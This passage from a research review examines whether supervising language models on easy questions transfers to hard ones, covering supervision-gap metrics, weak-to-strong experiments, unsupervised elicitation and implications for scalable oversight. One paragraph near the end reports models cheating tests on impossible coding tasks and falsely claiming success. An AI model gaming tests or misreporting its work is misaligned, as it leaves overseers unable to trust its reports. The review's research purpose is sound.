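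These models needed more loops in testing than in training to go beyond 12 hops, but too many loops made them worse again. Once a model had learned the general rule from easy questions, it needed little practice on harder ones. In a longer training run, one model took over 1.3 million updates to master chains of up to four hops, then very few more to reach 19 hops. After a model had mastered 20 hops, as few as 50 updates on 21-hop questions brought it above 90% on those. But the experiment had only 200 entities and 2,000 facts, and the long test chains used facts that the model had already practised combining.

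For language models that write their reasoning, the closest evidence comes from training on questions about fictional worlds. Kabra, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Synthetic Data Improves Multi-hop Reasoning*, used reinforcement learning on 10,000 computer-generated questions such as "Who is the nephew of the friend of the person who likes birdwatching?" The prompt supplied the facts. The training improved four models on all five tests of realistic questions, including MuSiQue, and raised the smallest model's F1 by between 56% and 131% of its original value. Fine-tuning on written solutions to the fictional questions didn't transfer to the realistic ones. The study shows that computer-generated questions can replace some that take more work to produce, but it doesn't show that short chains prepare a model for longer ones, because the training questions had between one and nine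 hops.

No one appears to have trained a language model on natural two-hop questions and reported its accuracy on three- and four-hop ones. MuSiQue could be used for this, since its training set has 14,376 two-hop questions and 1,175 four-hop questions. Researchers could train one copy of a model on 1,175 two-hop questions and another on the 1,175 four-hop questions, then test both copies and the original model on the 425 four-hop test questions. Running the experiment with and without written reasoning steps would show how much of any shortfall comes from having to combine the facts internally.

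## What changes with model size

Larger models usually answer more hard questions correctly, whatever labels they receive. A developer choosing which labels to collect also needs to know whether labels for easy questions stay nearly as good as labels for hard ones as models grow. Hase and colleagues asked this because models may eventually outperform the experts who label their training data, which might make them harder to supervise.

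Three easily confused quantities can change with model size: accuracy on hard questions after easy supervision; the shortfall, which is the number of points by which easy supervision trails hard supervision; and the supervision gap recovered (SGR), which is the share of the benefit of hard labels that easy labels provide. In this invented example, only accuracy changes.

| Model | Zero-shot | After easy supervision | After hard supervision | Shortfall | SGR |
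|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 30% | 38% | 40% | 2 points | 80% |
| Medium | 50% | 58% | 60% | 2 points | 80% |
| Large | 70% | 78% | 80% | 2 points | 80% |

The large model answers 40 more questions per hundred correctly than the small one, but easy labels are no better a substitute for hard labels than they were for the small model. The shortfall can also shrink even as SGR gets worse. If an even larger model scored 94% zero-shot, 95% after easy supervision and 96% after hard supervision, the shortfall would halve to one point, but SGR would fall to 50%.

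### Models with 1 to 70 billion weights

Hase and colleagues tested Llama 2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters on college questions from MMLU, with either ten high-school or ten college examples in the prompt. SGR was close to 100% at all three sizes, and they concluded that easy supervision remains effective as models grow.

The experiment could have missed a large trend, though, such as SGR falling by half between 7 and 70 billion weights. The 95% confidence interval for the 70-billion-weight model's SGR runs from 38% to 156%. If the estimates for the smaller models were equally uncertain and all the estimates were independent, the difference between any two sizes would have a margin of error of about 83 percentage points.

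Kordi and colleagues fine-tuned seven models with 1 to 14 billion parameters on questions from one difficulty bin at a time. The larger models were more accurate, but at every size training mostly helped with questions about as hard as the training questions. The researchers expect the same pattern at other sizes. They don't report a single measure of transfer for each model, so a modest change in transfer with size would be hard to see. Their finding that training on hard questions often helps with other hard questions but not with easy ones cites results from only the three largest models.

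The grid has no hard-supervised score, so neither the shortfall nor SGR can be calculated from it at any size. Its results therefore don't contradict the flat SGR in Llama 2.

Liu and colleagues fine-tuned mathematics models on problems of varying difficulty and found that the model with 7 billion parameters benefited from a wider range of difficulties than the one with 1.5 billion. They compared sizes only in mathematics, because their science experiment used a single model size.

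Their synthetic arithmetic experiment suggests that the best difficulty for training problems depends on a model's skill, even when its size is fixed. They trained two versions of the same 1.5-billion-parameter model, one on 10,000 problems with two to six operations and the other on 14,000 problems with two to eight. They then fine-tuned copies of each version on problems of a single length. The stronger version did best when fine-tuned on harder problems than those that worked best for the weaker one. The range of problems that improved accuracy also shifted towards harder ones, which implies that some easy problems that helped the weaker version did not help the stronger one.

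Liu and colleagues explain this with their two-gap account, in which a stronger model has to change less to learn a hard problem and so needs fewer examples to learn it reliably. The reinforcement learning results of Yadav and colleagues fit this explanation. Adding harder problems lowered the accuracy of their two smaller models but not of the largest, which had 3 billion weights.

If larger models learn more from hard questions, SGR could fall with size even though easy labels help just as much. Suppose a small model scores 30% on hard questions zero-shot and 35% after either easy or hard supervision, because it can't learn much from hard questions. Its SGR is 100%. A larger model scores 50% zero-shot, 55% after easy supervision and 60% after hard supervision. Easy labels still add five points, but SGR is only 50%.

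None of these studies tested this directly. Ten examples in a prompt may be too few to show it, since Liu and colleagues found that hard training data became more useful as the training set grew, and their smallest set had 1,000 examples.

### OpenAI's experiments with the GPT-4 family

*Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023), an early study by OpenAI researchers, covers the widest range of model sizes. It used base models from the same family as GPT-4, the largest of which took about ten million times as much computation to pretrain as the smallest. GPT-4 was among the most capable models of its time but is now several generations old, so the results are mainly of historical interest.

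The study by Burns and colleagues is best known for training large models on labels from smaller ones. An appendix reports separate experiments in which every label was correct and only the difficulty of the training examples varied. These experiments compared training on easy examples with training on examples of all difficulties and, in chess, also with zero-shot accuracy. They did not use the weaker model's accuracy, which was the baseline in the main experiments.

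For the language tasks, which included common-sense and science questions turned into two-way choices, the researchers measured an example's difficulty by training models of several sizes on other examples from the same task, then testing them on that example. The difficulty was the size of the smallest model that, along with every larger one, answered correctly. If four models of increasing size answered right, wrong, right and right, the difficulty was the size of the third.

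They then trained models only on examples at or below a maximum difficulty, which they varied. They kept the number of training examples the same and tested all the models on the same questions. Accuracy generally rose as the maximum increased. For small models, it rose and then fell, usually once the training set included examples too difficult for the model. Liu and colleagues later found a similar pattern with small mathematics models.

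Large models often did well even when trained only on easy examples. But the test questions covered all difficulties, and a large model can answer many of them without new labels, so high accuracy doesn't show that the easy training was responsible. SGR can't be calculated because the experiment has no zero-shot score and no separate score for hard questions.

In their chess experiment, Burns and colleagues used puzzles from Lichess, whose ratings reflect how often human players fail them. They fine-tuned models on puzzles rated below a cut-off between 800 and 1300, and counted puzzles rated above 2000 as hard. Most training sets had 50,000 puzzles. The models had to give only the first move, but each rating applies to the whole solution, so some highly rated puzzles may have had an easy first move.

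Training on easy puzzles raised average accuracy above the zero-shot baseline. The benefit extended beyond the training range, often to puzzles rated 1500 or more. But on the hard puzzles, the models did about the same as zero-shot or slightly worse. SGR on those puzzles was therefore about zero or negative, as long as training on hard puzzles would have helped. Burns and colleagues plotted these results for several model sizes and described the same general pattern, but did not identify a size at which the models began to improve on the hardest puzzles.

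This pattern looks much like the later grid of results from Kordi and colleagues, with gains near the training difficulty and none far from it. Chess is a narrow skill, so this result is weak evidence about exams, but it does show that training on easy problems can fail on hard ones even with 50,000 correct labels and models as large as GPT-4.

In a third, preliminary experiment, Burns and colleagues had GPT-4 compare pairs of language examples and judge which was easier, then trained models on the easiest 30% or 50%. Accuracy rose faster with model size than it did when models trained on a weaker model's labels, so larger models seemed to benefit more from correct labels on easy examples than from unreliable labels. But GPT-4 tended to rate longer questions as harder, even though some were easy for small models because they gave more context. Burns and colleagues warn that noisy ratings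 could make the transfer from easy to hard examples look better than it was, presumably because some hard examples would end up in the "easy" training set.

### How the choice of baseline can create a trend

In the main experiments, the share of the gap that large models recovered when trained on a weak model's labels rose with their size on language tasks and fell with their size on chess puzzles. These trends are not evidence about SGR, because the gap is measured from the weak model's accuracy, so the share recovered can rise just because a larger model knows more to begin with. In the invented example below, the weak model scores 60%.

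| Model trained on the weak model's labels | Zero-shot | After weak labels | After correct labels | Gap recovered, weak model as baseline | Gap recovered, zero-shot as baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 62% | 66% | 72% | 50% | 40% |
| Large | 80% | 82% | 85% | 88% | 40% |

The large model seems to make far better use of the labels when the weak model is the baseline, but there is no difference between the two models when the baseline is zero-shot accuracy.

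A similar effect may have contributed to the trend on language tasks. When Burns and colleagues tested seven of these tasks, zero-shot accuracy was poor for most model sizes but much higher for the largest. This effect can't be the full explanation, since the ratio fell with size in chess. Comparisons across model sizes should therefore report zero-shot accuracy for each model.

### A fixed set of hard questions becomes easy

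Apart from the OpenAI study, these comparisons cover a narrow range of model sizes. The largest Llama 2 model has ten times as many weights as the smallest. On real mathematics problems, Liu and colleagues compared only two sizes, the larger less than five times the size of the smaller. The models date from 2023 and 2024, and many did poorly on questions that current models answer easily.

Comparing model sizes on a fixed set of questions is also problematic because the same question can be harder for one model than for another. Under the Rasch model described earlier, a language model of ability 0 has a 12% chance of correctly answering a question of difficulty 2, while one of ability 4 has an 88% chance. An experimenter who labels this question "hard" for both is testing the stronger one on a question it would usually answer correctly.

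Some questions that sound advanced were already easy for the models on the leaderboard. For example, one question in GPQA-Extended is about depositing thin films with short, intense pulses of plasma. It is labeled postgraduate level, but it is in the easiest tenth of questions for language models. Llama 3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B both answered it correctly.

Models have improved a lot since then. Several developers now report scores above 90% for their leading models on GPQA Diamond, a 198-question subset of GPQA. Hase and colleagues cite estimates that experts score 89.8% on MMLU and at most 72% on GPQA. The GPQA estimate doesn't apply exactly to the Diamond subset, which its makers chose partly because experts agreed on the answers.

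A model that scores 95%, for instance, gets about ten of the 198 questions wrong, so even perfect supervision could add only five percentage points. Easy and hard labels might each correct two or three answers, and a difference of one answer would change SGR greatly. Some of the ten errors may also come from faults in the question or the answer key, as most of GPT-5.6 Sol's consistent failures in physics did.

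This result is enough for a developer who only wants a high score on such an exam, because labels of any kind could raise the score only slightly. It doesn't show whether easy labels would help the same model with questions it still can't answer.

### Tests for current models

No one appears to have published a comparison of easy and hard supervision on a 2026 frontier model, though laboratories may have run such experiments privately. Outsiders usually can't inspect a commercial model's activations or change all its weights, but they could run the in-context version, which requires only prompts and a way to score the answers.

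The test questions can be the same for every model or chosen separately for each one. Using the same questions shows how the value of easy labels changes for one particular exam, but as models improve, the gap between zero-shot and hard-supervised accuracy closes and SGR becomes meaningless. Choosing questions separately tests whether easy labels still help near the limit of each model's ability. The test questions are chosen so that every model has about the same zero-shot accuracy, say 40%, and the easy examples come from questions the model answers correctly 90% of the time. The experimenter should select the questions using one set of attempts and measure zero-shot accuracy using another. Otherwise, questions that the model failed by bad luck will look harder than they are, and accuracy will seem to rise even if the labels do nothing.

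For reasoning, computer-generated problems are the most practical choice because experimenters can calculate the answers exactly and make the problems longer as models improve. For example, the Prolog deductions of Al-Negheimish and colleagues were still hard for GPT-5.5 at depth 20. Researchers could write one prompt with worked depth-4 solutions and another with worked depth-20 solutions, then use each to test models of several sizes from the same family on new depth-20 problems. The depth-20 solutions would be far longer, so a third prompt with enough depth-4 solutions to match their total length would help separate the effects of length and depth.

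Generated problems can't show whether easy labels help a model recall specialised knowledge. The best starting point for testing this may be the 668 questions from Humanity's Last Exam that Zhai and colleagues found needed no changes, provided the model being tested still fails many of them. Ten could serve as the hard examples, leaving 658 for testing. If easy and hard examples led to different results on 10% of these, the experiment would measure the shortfall from using easy examples to within about 2.4 points, not counting variation from the choice of examples. The easy examples would have to come from elsewhere, such as undergraduate questions in the same subjects, and the experimenter would need to rewrite them to match the format of the hard ones so that a difference in style isn't mistaken for a difference in difficulty.

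Even a set of very hard questions may leave out problems developers will meet in practice. Canavan and colleagues note that easy-to-hard methods performed well on standard benchmarks in earlier work, and they designed less tidy tests, some with imbalanced training sets. Running those tests on several sizes of one model family would show whether larger models are less affected by such flaws or just score higher overall.

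## Whether easy supervision teaches or elicits

Ten high-school questions with answers in the prompt raised Llama 2 70B's accuracy on college science questions by about five points. Choosing one of four options takes two bits, so the ten answers carry only 20 bits of information, far too few to describe any college chemistry the model didn't already know. The questions add more text, but none of it is college material.

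There are four main explanations for such gains, and each predicts something that the others don't.

| Explanation | What the easy labels do | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| New skill | Teach the model something it couldn't do | Gains need many examples and keep growing with more |
| Elicitation | Get the model to use knowledge or skill it already has | A few examples are enough, and labels made by the model itself work nearly as well as correct ones |
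| Answer format | Show the model how to respond | Trivial questions in the same format work as well as hard ones |
| Memorised answers | Help the model recall test answers it saw in pretraining | The gain disappears on questions written after pretraining |

More than one explanation can be true of the same gain, and they overlap, since showing a model the right format is arguably a weak form of elicitation. But they have different consequences for a developer. Almost any examples will fix a format problem, memorised answers don't help with new questions, and elicitation can't go beyond the abilities the model already has.

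### When training does teach

Some of the experiments described earlier clearly taught a new skill. RoBERTa could only guess at deduction problems before training, but after training on shorter ones it solved nearly all the five-step problems. The small models trained from scratch on invented facts had no earlier knowledge to elicit. But these experiments used hundreds or thousands of times as many examples as the two-tier study.

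Facts seem especially hard to teach by fine-tuning. Gekhman and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, sorted factual questions by how reliably a model could already answer them, then fine-tuned the model on sets with different shares of unfamiliar facts. The model learned the unfamiliar facts more slowly than the familiar ones. As it learned them, it made more mistakes on other questions, roughly in proportion to the number it had learned. Stopping training early avoided most of the harm, because the model had by then learned few of the unfamiliar facts. The most useful training questions were those the model had answered correctly only some of the time.

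Easy labels may compare so well with hard ones in fine-tuning partly because hard questions probably contain more facts that the model doesn't know. Training on those facts may do damage that offsets some of the benefit of harder material. Nobody has tested this explanation in an easy-to-hard experiment, and it wouldn't apply to examples in a prompt.

### Labels that the model made itself

Hase and colleagues favour elicitation. They suggest that a model's activations may distinguish true statements from false ones similarly across subjects and levels of difficulty. Easy examples could then lead the model to answer according to that distinction, which would help as much with hard questions as with easy ones. The small number of examples is consistent with this account, but also with the format and memorisation explanations.

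More direct evidence comes from training a model on its own labels. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, gave pretrained models a set of claims to judge true or false, with no correct answers. Their method searches for the set of labels with the highest score:

score = α × (mutual predictability) − (number of contradictions)

Mutual predictability measures how well the model can predict each label from all the others, and α sets its weight in the score. For example, if the claim that honesty is more harmless than lying is labelled "true", the model assigns a higher probability to "true" for the claim that writing correct code is more harmless than cheating on its tests. Labelling every claim "true" would also make the labels predictable, so the score penalises contradictions, such as calling A better than B and also B better than A.

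The search starts with a few random labels, typically eight. It then repeatedly picks a claim, gives it the label that is most likely under the model given the existing labels, and fixes any contradictions. It keeps the change if the score rises and sometimes if the score falls, which helps it escape a poor set of early labels. Wen and colleagues then trained or prompted the model with the finished labels and tested it on new claims.

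| Task | Zero-shot | Model's own labels | Comparison labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging solutions to GSM8K problems | About 48% | 77.0% | 78.1% (correct labels) |
| Judging answers on TruthfulQA | About 60% | 90.9% | 92.0% (correct labels) |
| Judging which reply is more helpful and harmless | About 50% | 68.0% | 65.5% (human labels) |

Training on the model's own labels gave about 96% of the gain from correct labels on GSM8K and 97% on TruthfulQA. Apart from the rule about contradictions, these labels contained nothing about the answers that the model couldn't already work out, so this gain can't have come from teaching. On the third task, the model's labels worked better than human labels, probably because the training data had only one person's opinion per item, while the test used the majority opinion of four people.

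Wen and colleagues tested whether error tolerance alone explained why the models didn't need correct labels. They made sets of labels that were as accurate as the model's own but had randomly placed mistakes. These labels worked substantially less well. The model's own mistakes were presumably consistent with how it already processed the task, so they didn't disrupt its training as random ones did.

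The method fails when the model has no information about the experimenter's criterion. In one test, the "better" of two poems was always the one that mentioned the sun. With its own labels, the model did no better than guessing, because its judgments of poem quality don't depend on mentions of the sun. Any elicitation without labels has this limit. A few correct examples might have revealed the rule, so easy labels can supply information that the model's own labels can't.

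These experiments show that elicitation alone can produce large gains, which supports Hase and colleagues' explanation. But they involve judging proposed answers, and Wen and colleagues didn't separate easy questions from hard ones, so the experiments don't test that explanation on easy-to-hard generalization.

### How much is only format

Prompts with random labels often provide much of the benefit of prompts with correct labels, which supports the format explanation. Llama 2 70B's large improvement on GSM8K after only eight examples also supports it.

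Hase and colleagues tested the explanation with prompts that had the right format but almost no other content. They had ChatGPT write 50 trivial multiple-choice questions for MMLU and 40 trivial yes-or-no questions for StrategyQA. One is about what people use to wash dishes, with soap among the options, and another is about whether a broom can sweep a floor. If examples only showed the format, these would work as well as real exam questions. Hase and colleagues report that accuracy varied with the difficulty of the examples and not just with their format, but their text doesn't quantify the difference.

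Their grade-level results, described earlier, suggest its likely size. The prompt template was the same for ARC and MMLU, so third-grade and college examples differed in content but not in layout. Llama 2 70B gained 3.0 points from third-grade questions and 5.3 from college questions. If third-grade questions show the format as well as college ones do, format can explain at most 3.0 points of the gain from college questions. The other 2.3 points, or about 14 questions out of 603, need a different explanation. This difference was about as large for Mixtral but under a point for the other two large models, so the effect is neither large nor consistent.

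Difficulty may not cause the difference either. The trivial questions are about household objects, so they also don't show the model that the test is about science. The published StrategyQA samples contain only yes-or-no answers, whereas the usual examples include written reasoning. If Hase and colleagues compared the two directly, the missing reasoning could explain part of the gap.

Using this test to defend the main result creates some tension, because the argument against the format explanation works only if the difficulty of the examples matters, and the main result is that it hardly does. Both can be true if accuracy rises with the difficulty of the examples up to a point, say around high-school questions, and then levels off. But on ARC, easy, medium and hard examples gave almost identical scores, which fits a pure format explanation.

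*LIMA* (2023) proposed a broader version of the format explanation, the superficial alignment hypothesis. It holds that a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that later training mainly teaches it which style and format to use with people. The paper based this on an experiment that fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter model on only 1,000 carefully chosen prompts and responses. Human raters judged the model's answers as good as or better than GPT-4's in 43% of cases.

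Critics have since argued that the hypothesis fits conversation better than reasoning. Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, found that accuracy on tasks such as mathematics kept rising as they added fine-tuning examples, whereas a model that was only learning a style should stop improving after a few hundred. People comparing two chatbots may also reward a fluent, well-organised answer without noticing that it is wrong, so their preferences are a poor test of ability.

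Wen and colleagues cite contrary evidence from research published in 2025. Given enough attempts at each problem, pretrained models solved at least as many problems as versions further trained with rewards for correct answers. On this view, the training made correct answers more frequent but didn't enable the models to solve problems they couldn't solve before.

Whether training teaches a model to solve a problem or elicits an ability it already had depends on how many attempts the model is allowed. A model that solves a problem in 2% of its attempts has an 87% chance of solving it at least once in 100. Training that raises its success rate to 60% adds little by this measure, but it is a great improvement for a user who asks the question once. The measure is even less useful for multiple-choice questions, because random guessing eventually finds every answer.

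### Memorised test answers

All four datasets in the two-tier study were public before the models were trained, so Hase and colleagues say they can't be certain that the models were generalizing from easy to hard questions rather than recalling answers. The developers of Llama 2 and Mixtral didn't release the training text. Even if they had, finding every copy of a test question is an unsolved problem, because a website might paraphrase the question, translate it or discuss the answer without quoting it.

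Memorised answers could produce a high SGR without any generalization. In an invented example, labelled examples, whether easy or hard, lead the model to recall memorised answers to 5% of the questions. Hard labels also bring a genuine improvement of two points, while easy labels bring none.

| Test | Zero-shot | After easy supervision | After hard supervision | SGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public exam, some answers memorised | 50% | 55% | 57% | 71% |
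| New exam, no answers memorised | 50% | 50% | 52% | 0% |

Wen and colleagues argue that contamination is unlikely in their experiments, partly because their models scored close to guessing when given no examples (zero-shot). But this isn't strong evidence, because Qwen-72B also scored only slightly above guessing on StrategyQA, which it had probably trained on. Elicitation assumes that zero-shot accuracy can understate what a model knows, and this applies to memorised answers as much as to real understanding. They also have better arguments. They turned GSM8K and TruthfulQA into true-or-false judgements, which differ from the original questions, and they repeated their method on data for training an assistant that wasn't in the model's pretraining text. A version of Claude 4 Sonnet trained with its own labels for 5,000 pairs of responses was, on average, as good an assistant as one trained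 with professional human labels, though it was worse at mathematics and code.

The clearest test would use exam questions written after the model's training data ended. An experimenter would run the usual three conditions on these questions and on older ones of similar difficulty. If SGR were about the same on both, memorised answers couldn't explain it. If SGR were much lower on the new questions, much of the success on the older ones would probably be recall. The new questions should cover established knowledge, such as ordinary college chemistry, because questions about recent discoveries would test whether the model can answer without knowing the facts.

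Old open models suit this well. Llama 2's weights are still available, and every exam written since its release in 2023 is absent from its training data. An experiment on a current model would need newer questions and would have to use them before they spread online.

### What the labels elicit

Training on easy labels can elicit something other than the truth. If every correct answer in the easy set is also what an educated person would believe, a model that learned to give the true answer would do as well on the easy questions as one that learned to give the answer educated people believe. The two models would give different answers on hard questions that experts get wrong.

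Canavan and colleagues tested this kind of failure by training a linear probe on an extremely easy task, judging claims that one number is larger than another. They then applied the probe to harder material, alongside several methods that need no labels. The models, Llama 3.1 8B and 70B, had to judge each claim without writing out any reasoning.

One set of tests added a distracting feature to pairs of GSM8K solutions, each with one right and one wrong. The line reporting a professor's answer, described earlier, lowered the accuracy of most methods by more than ten points. Extra punctuation in one solution changed the accuracy of most methods by less than five points, and putting one solution in a different tense changed it by less than two. Canavan and colleagues suggest that the professor's opinion had the largest effect because it is the most prominent of these features to the model.

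Another test used politicians' statements from a fact-checking website, with a prompt asking whether each statement was factually correct. Except for combinations of many probes, almost every method, including the number-comparison probe, produced labels that matched the statements' political leaning better than their accuracy. The number-comparison probe's training labels were all correct and had nothing to do with politics, but the direction it found in the model's activations did not isolate factual accuracy.

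Easy labels did have an advantage when the unlabelled training data was lopsided. Canavan and colleagues tested how well methods separate safe sequences of computer commands from malicious ones. They scored each method by the chance that it ranks a random malicious sequence as more suspicious than a random safe one, so guessing gives 0.5. When at least 99% of the training sequences were safe, no method except the number-comparison probe scored above 0.75. The probe scored 0.87 with the larger model, because it did not use the lopsided data, but only 0.67 with the smaller model.

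The 0.87 is surprisingly good for a probe trained only on number comparisons, but the test may have been easier than it looks because the probe could tell some sequences apart by writing style. More than half of the safe sequences included a command from a weaker model, while none of the malicious ones did.

The last test was the mixture of GSM8K solutions and political opinions mentioned earlier. A good method should give right solutions high scores, wrong ones low scores, and opinions something in between. Canavan and colleagues compared how widely the scores spread on the two kinds of claim:

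relative confidence = ½V₁ / (½V₁ + ½V₂ + ¼d²)

V₁ is the variance of the scores on mathematics, V₂ is the variance on political opinions, and d is the difference between the two averages. A method that gave every opinion the average mathematics score would reach 100%, and one that spread its scores identically on both would get 50%. Every method without labels for the target task stayed below 60%, including some that were good at ranking right solutions above wrong ones. If the averages were equal, the variance on opinions was more than two-thirds of the variance on mathematics, so the methods were nearly as confident about opinions, which have no right answer, as about mathematics.

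Much newer models have a related problem. On impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed success in 29% of samples, according to developers' figures cited in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026).

No method passed all of Canavan and colleagues' tests, and combining easy labels with unlabelled data helped only partly. But the tests are harsher than a normal exam, because comparing two numbers is much further from any of the target tasks than high-school chemistry is from college chemistry. Canavan and colleagues also didn't fine-tune any models, and they acknowledge that mixing arithmetic with politics is unrealistic. Their results are a reason to check a given set of hard questions for misleading features, but they don't overturn the results on ARC or MMLU.

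### What this means for oversight

Hase and colleagues conclude that scalable oversight may be easier than people had thought. If a model already has the knowledge to answer hard questions, its developers only have to get it to use that knowledge, not supply it in the labels, and easy questions seem to work well for this. Hase and colleagues hope this will make models useful in fields such as medicine and law without taking much of experts' time.

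Elicitation can't supply knowledge a model lacks. In *CHAI Presentation*, Hase accepts this limit and says the aim is to elicit knowledge that researchers suspect a model has but don't have themselves, "not teach something new". The limit is less severe for reasoning than for facts. A model that knows the rules of arithmetic can work out a sum that nobody has written down, but it can't work out an unrecorded measurement.

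Wen and colleagues may have found an example of the limit. They trained Claude models to judge which of two responses was better. On two difficult test sets, one of them in mathematics, most of the judges performed close to chance, whether their labels came from people or from the model. Only Claude 4 Sonnet trained on 5,000 human labels did much better, at 66%. The experiment can't show whether those labels taught it something or elicited an ability that training on its own labels had not, but either way good labels for the actual task were worth collecting.

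Bowkis and colleagues, at the UK's AI Security Institute, raise a different problem, which remains even if the model has the knowledge. They consider plans to have AI systems do AI safety research. Much of that work has no clear standard of success, and people's judgement of it is systematically unreliable. One solution would be to train a model on an easier substitute task and rely on generalization. For example, a developer might want a model to design an experiment that reveals whether another model is being honest. Good designs are hard to recognise, so the developer could instead train the model to predict the results of existing honesty tests, because those predictions are easy to check.

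A model that predicts those results well may still be unable to design a better test. If the existing tests measure honesty badly, the model will learn to predict bad measurements. To find out whether the training transferred, the developer would have to judge the model's designs, which is the task that was too hard to supervise. Bowkis and colleagues suggest either developing a theory of generalization good enough to predict when transfer will happen or finding better methods of checking the hard task.

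Easy-to-hard experiments on exams avoid this problem by having an answer key. A developer with no key can't calculate SGR or notice that a probe is tracking political leaning. Hase and colleagues' results make successful transfer without a key more plausible, but only to the extent that the new questions resemble the ones they tested. The research judgements that worry Bowkis and colleagues often lack the definite, agreed answer that a college physics problem has, so their argument is much stronger against relying on easy labels for research than for specialised exam questions. They offer no experiments of their own, so how often transfer fails on such research tasks is still unknown.

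They do propose a way to measure it. Experimenters could take research that finished after a model's training data ended, train the model on an easier substitute task, and use the known outcomes to check how well it handles the decisions the researchers faced. Using weaker models with earlier cut-off dates would give them more completed projects to test on. The test would cover harder and messier problems than any exam in the studies so far, but only problems that people eventually settled.
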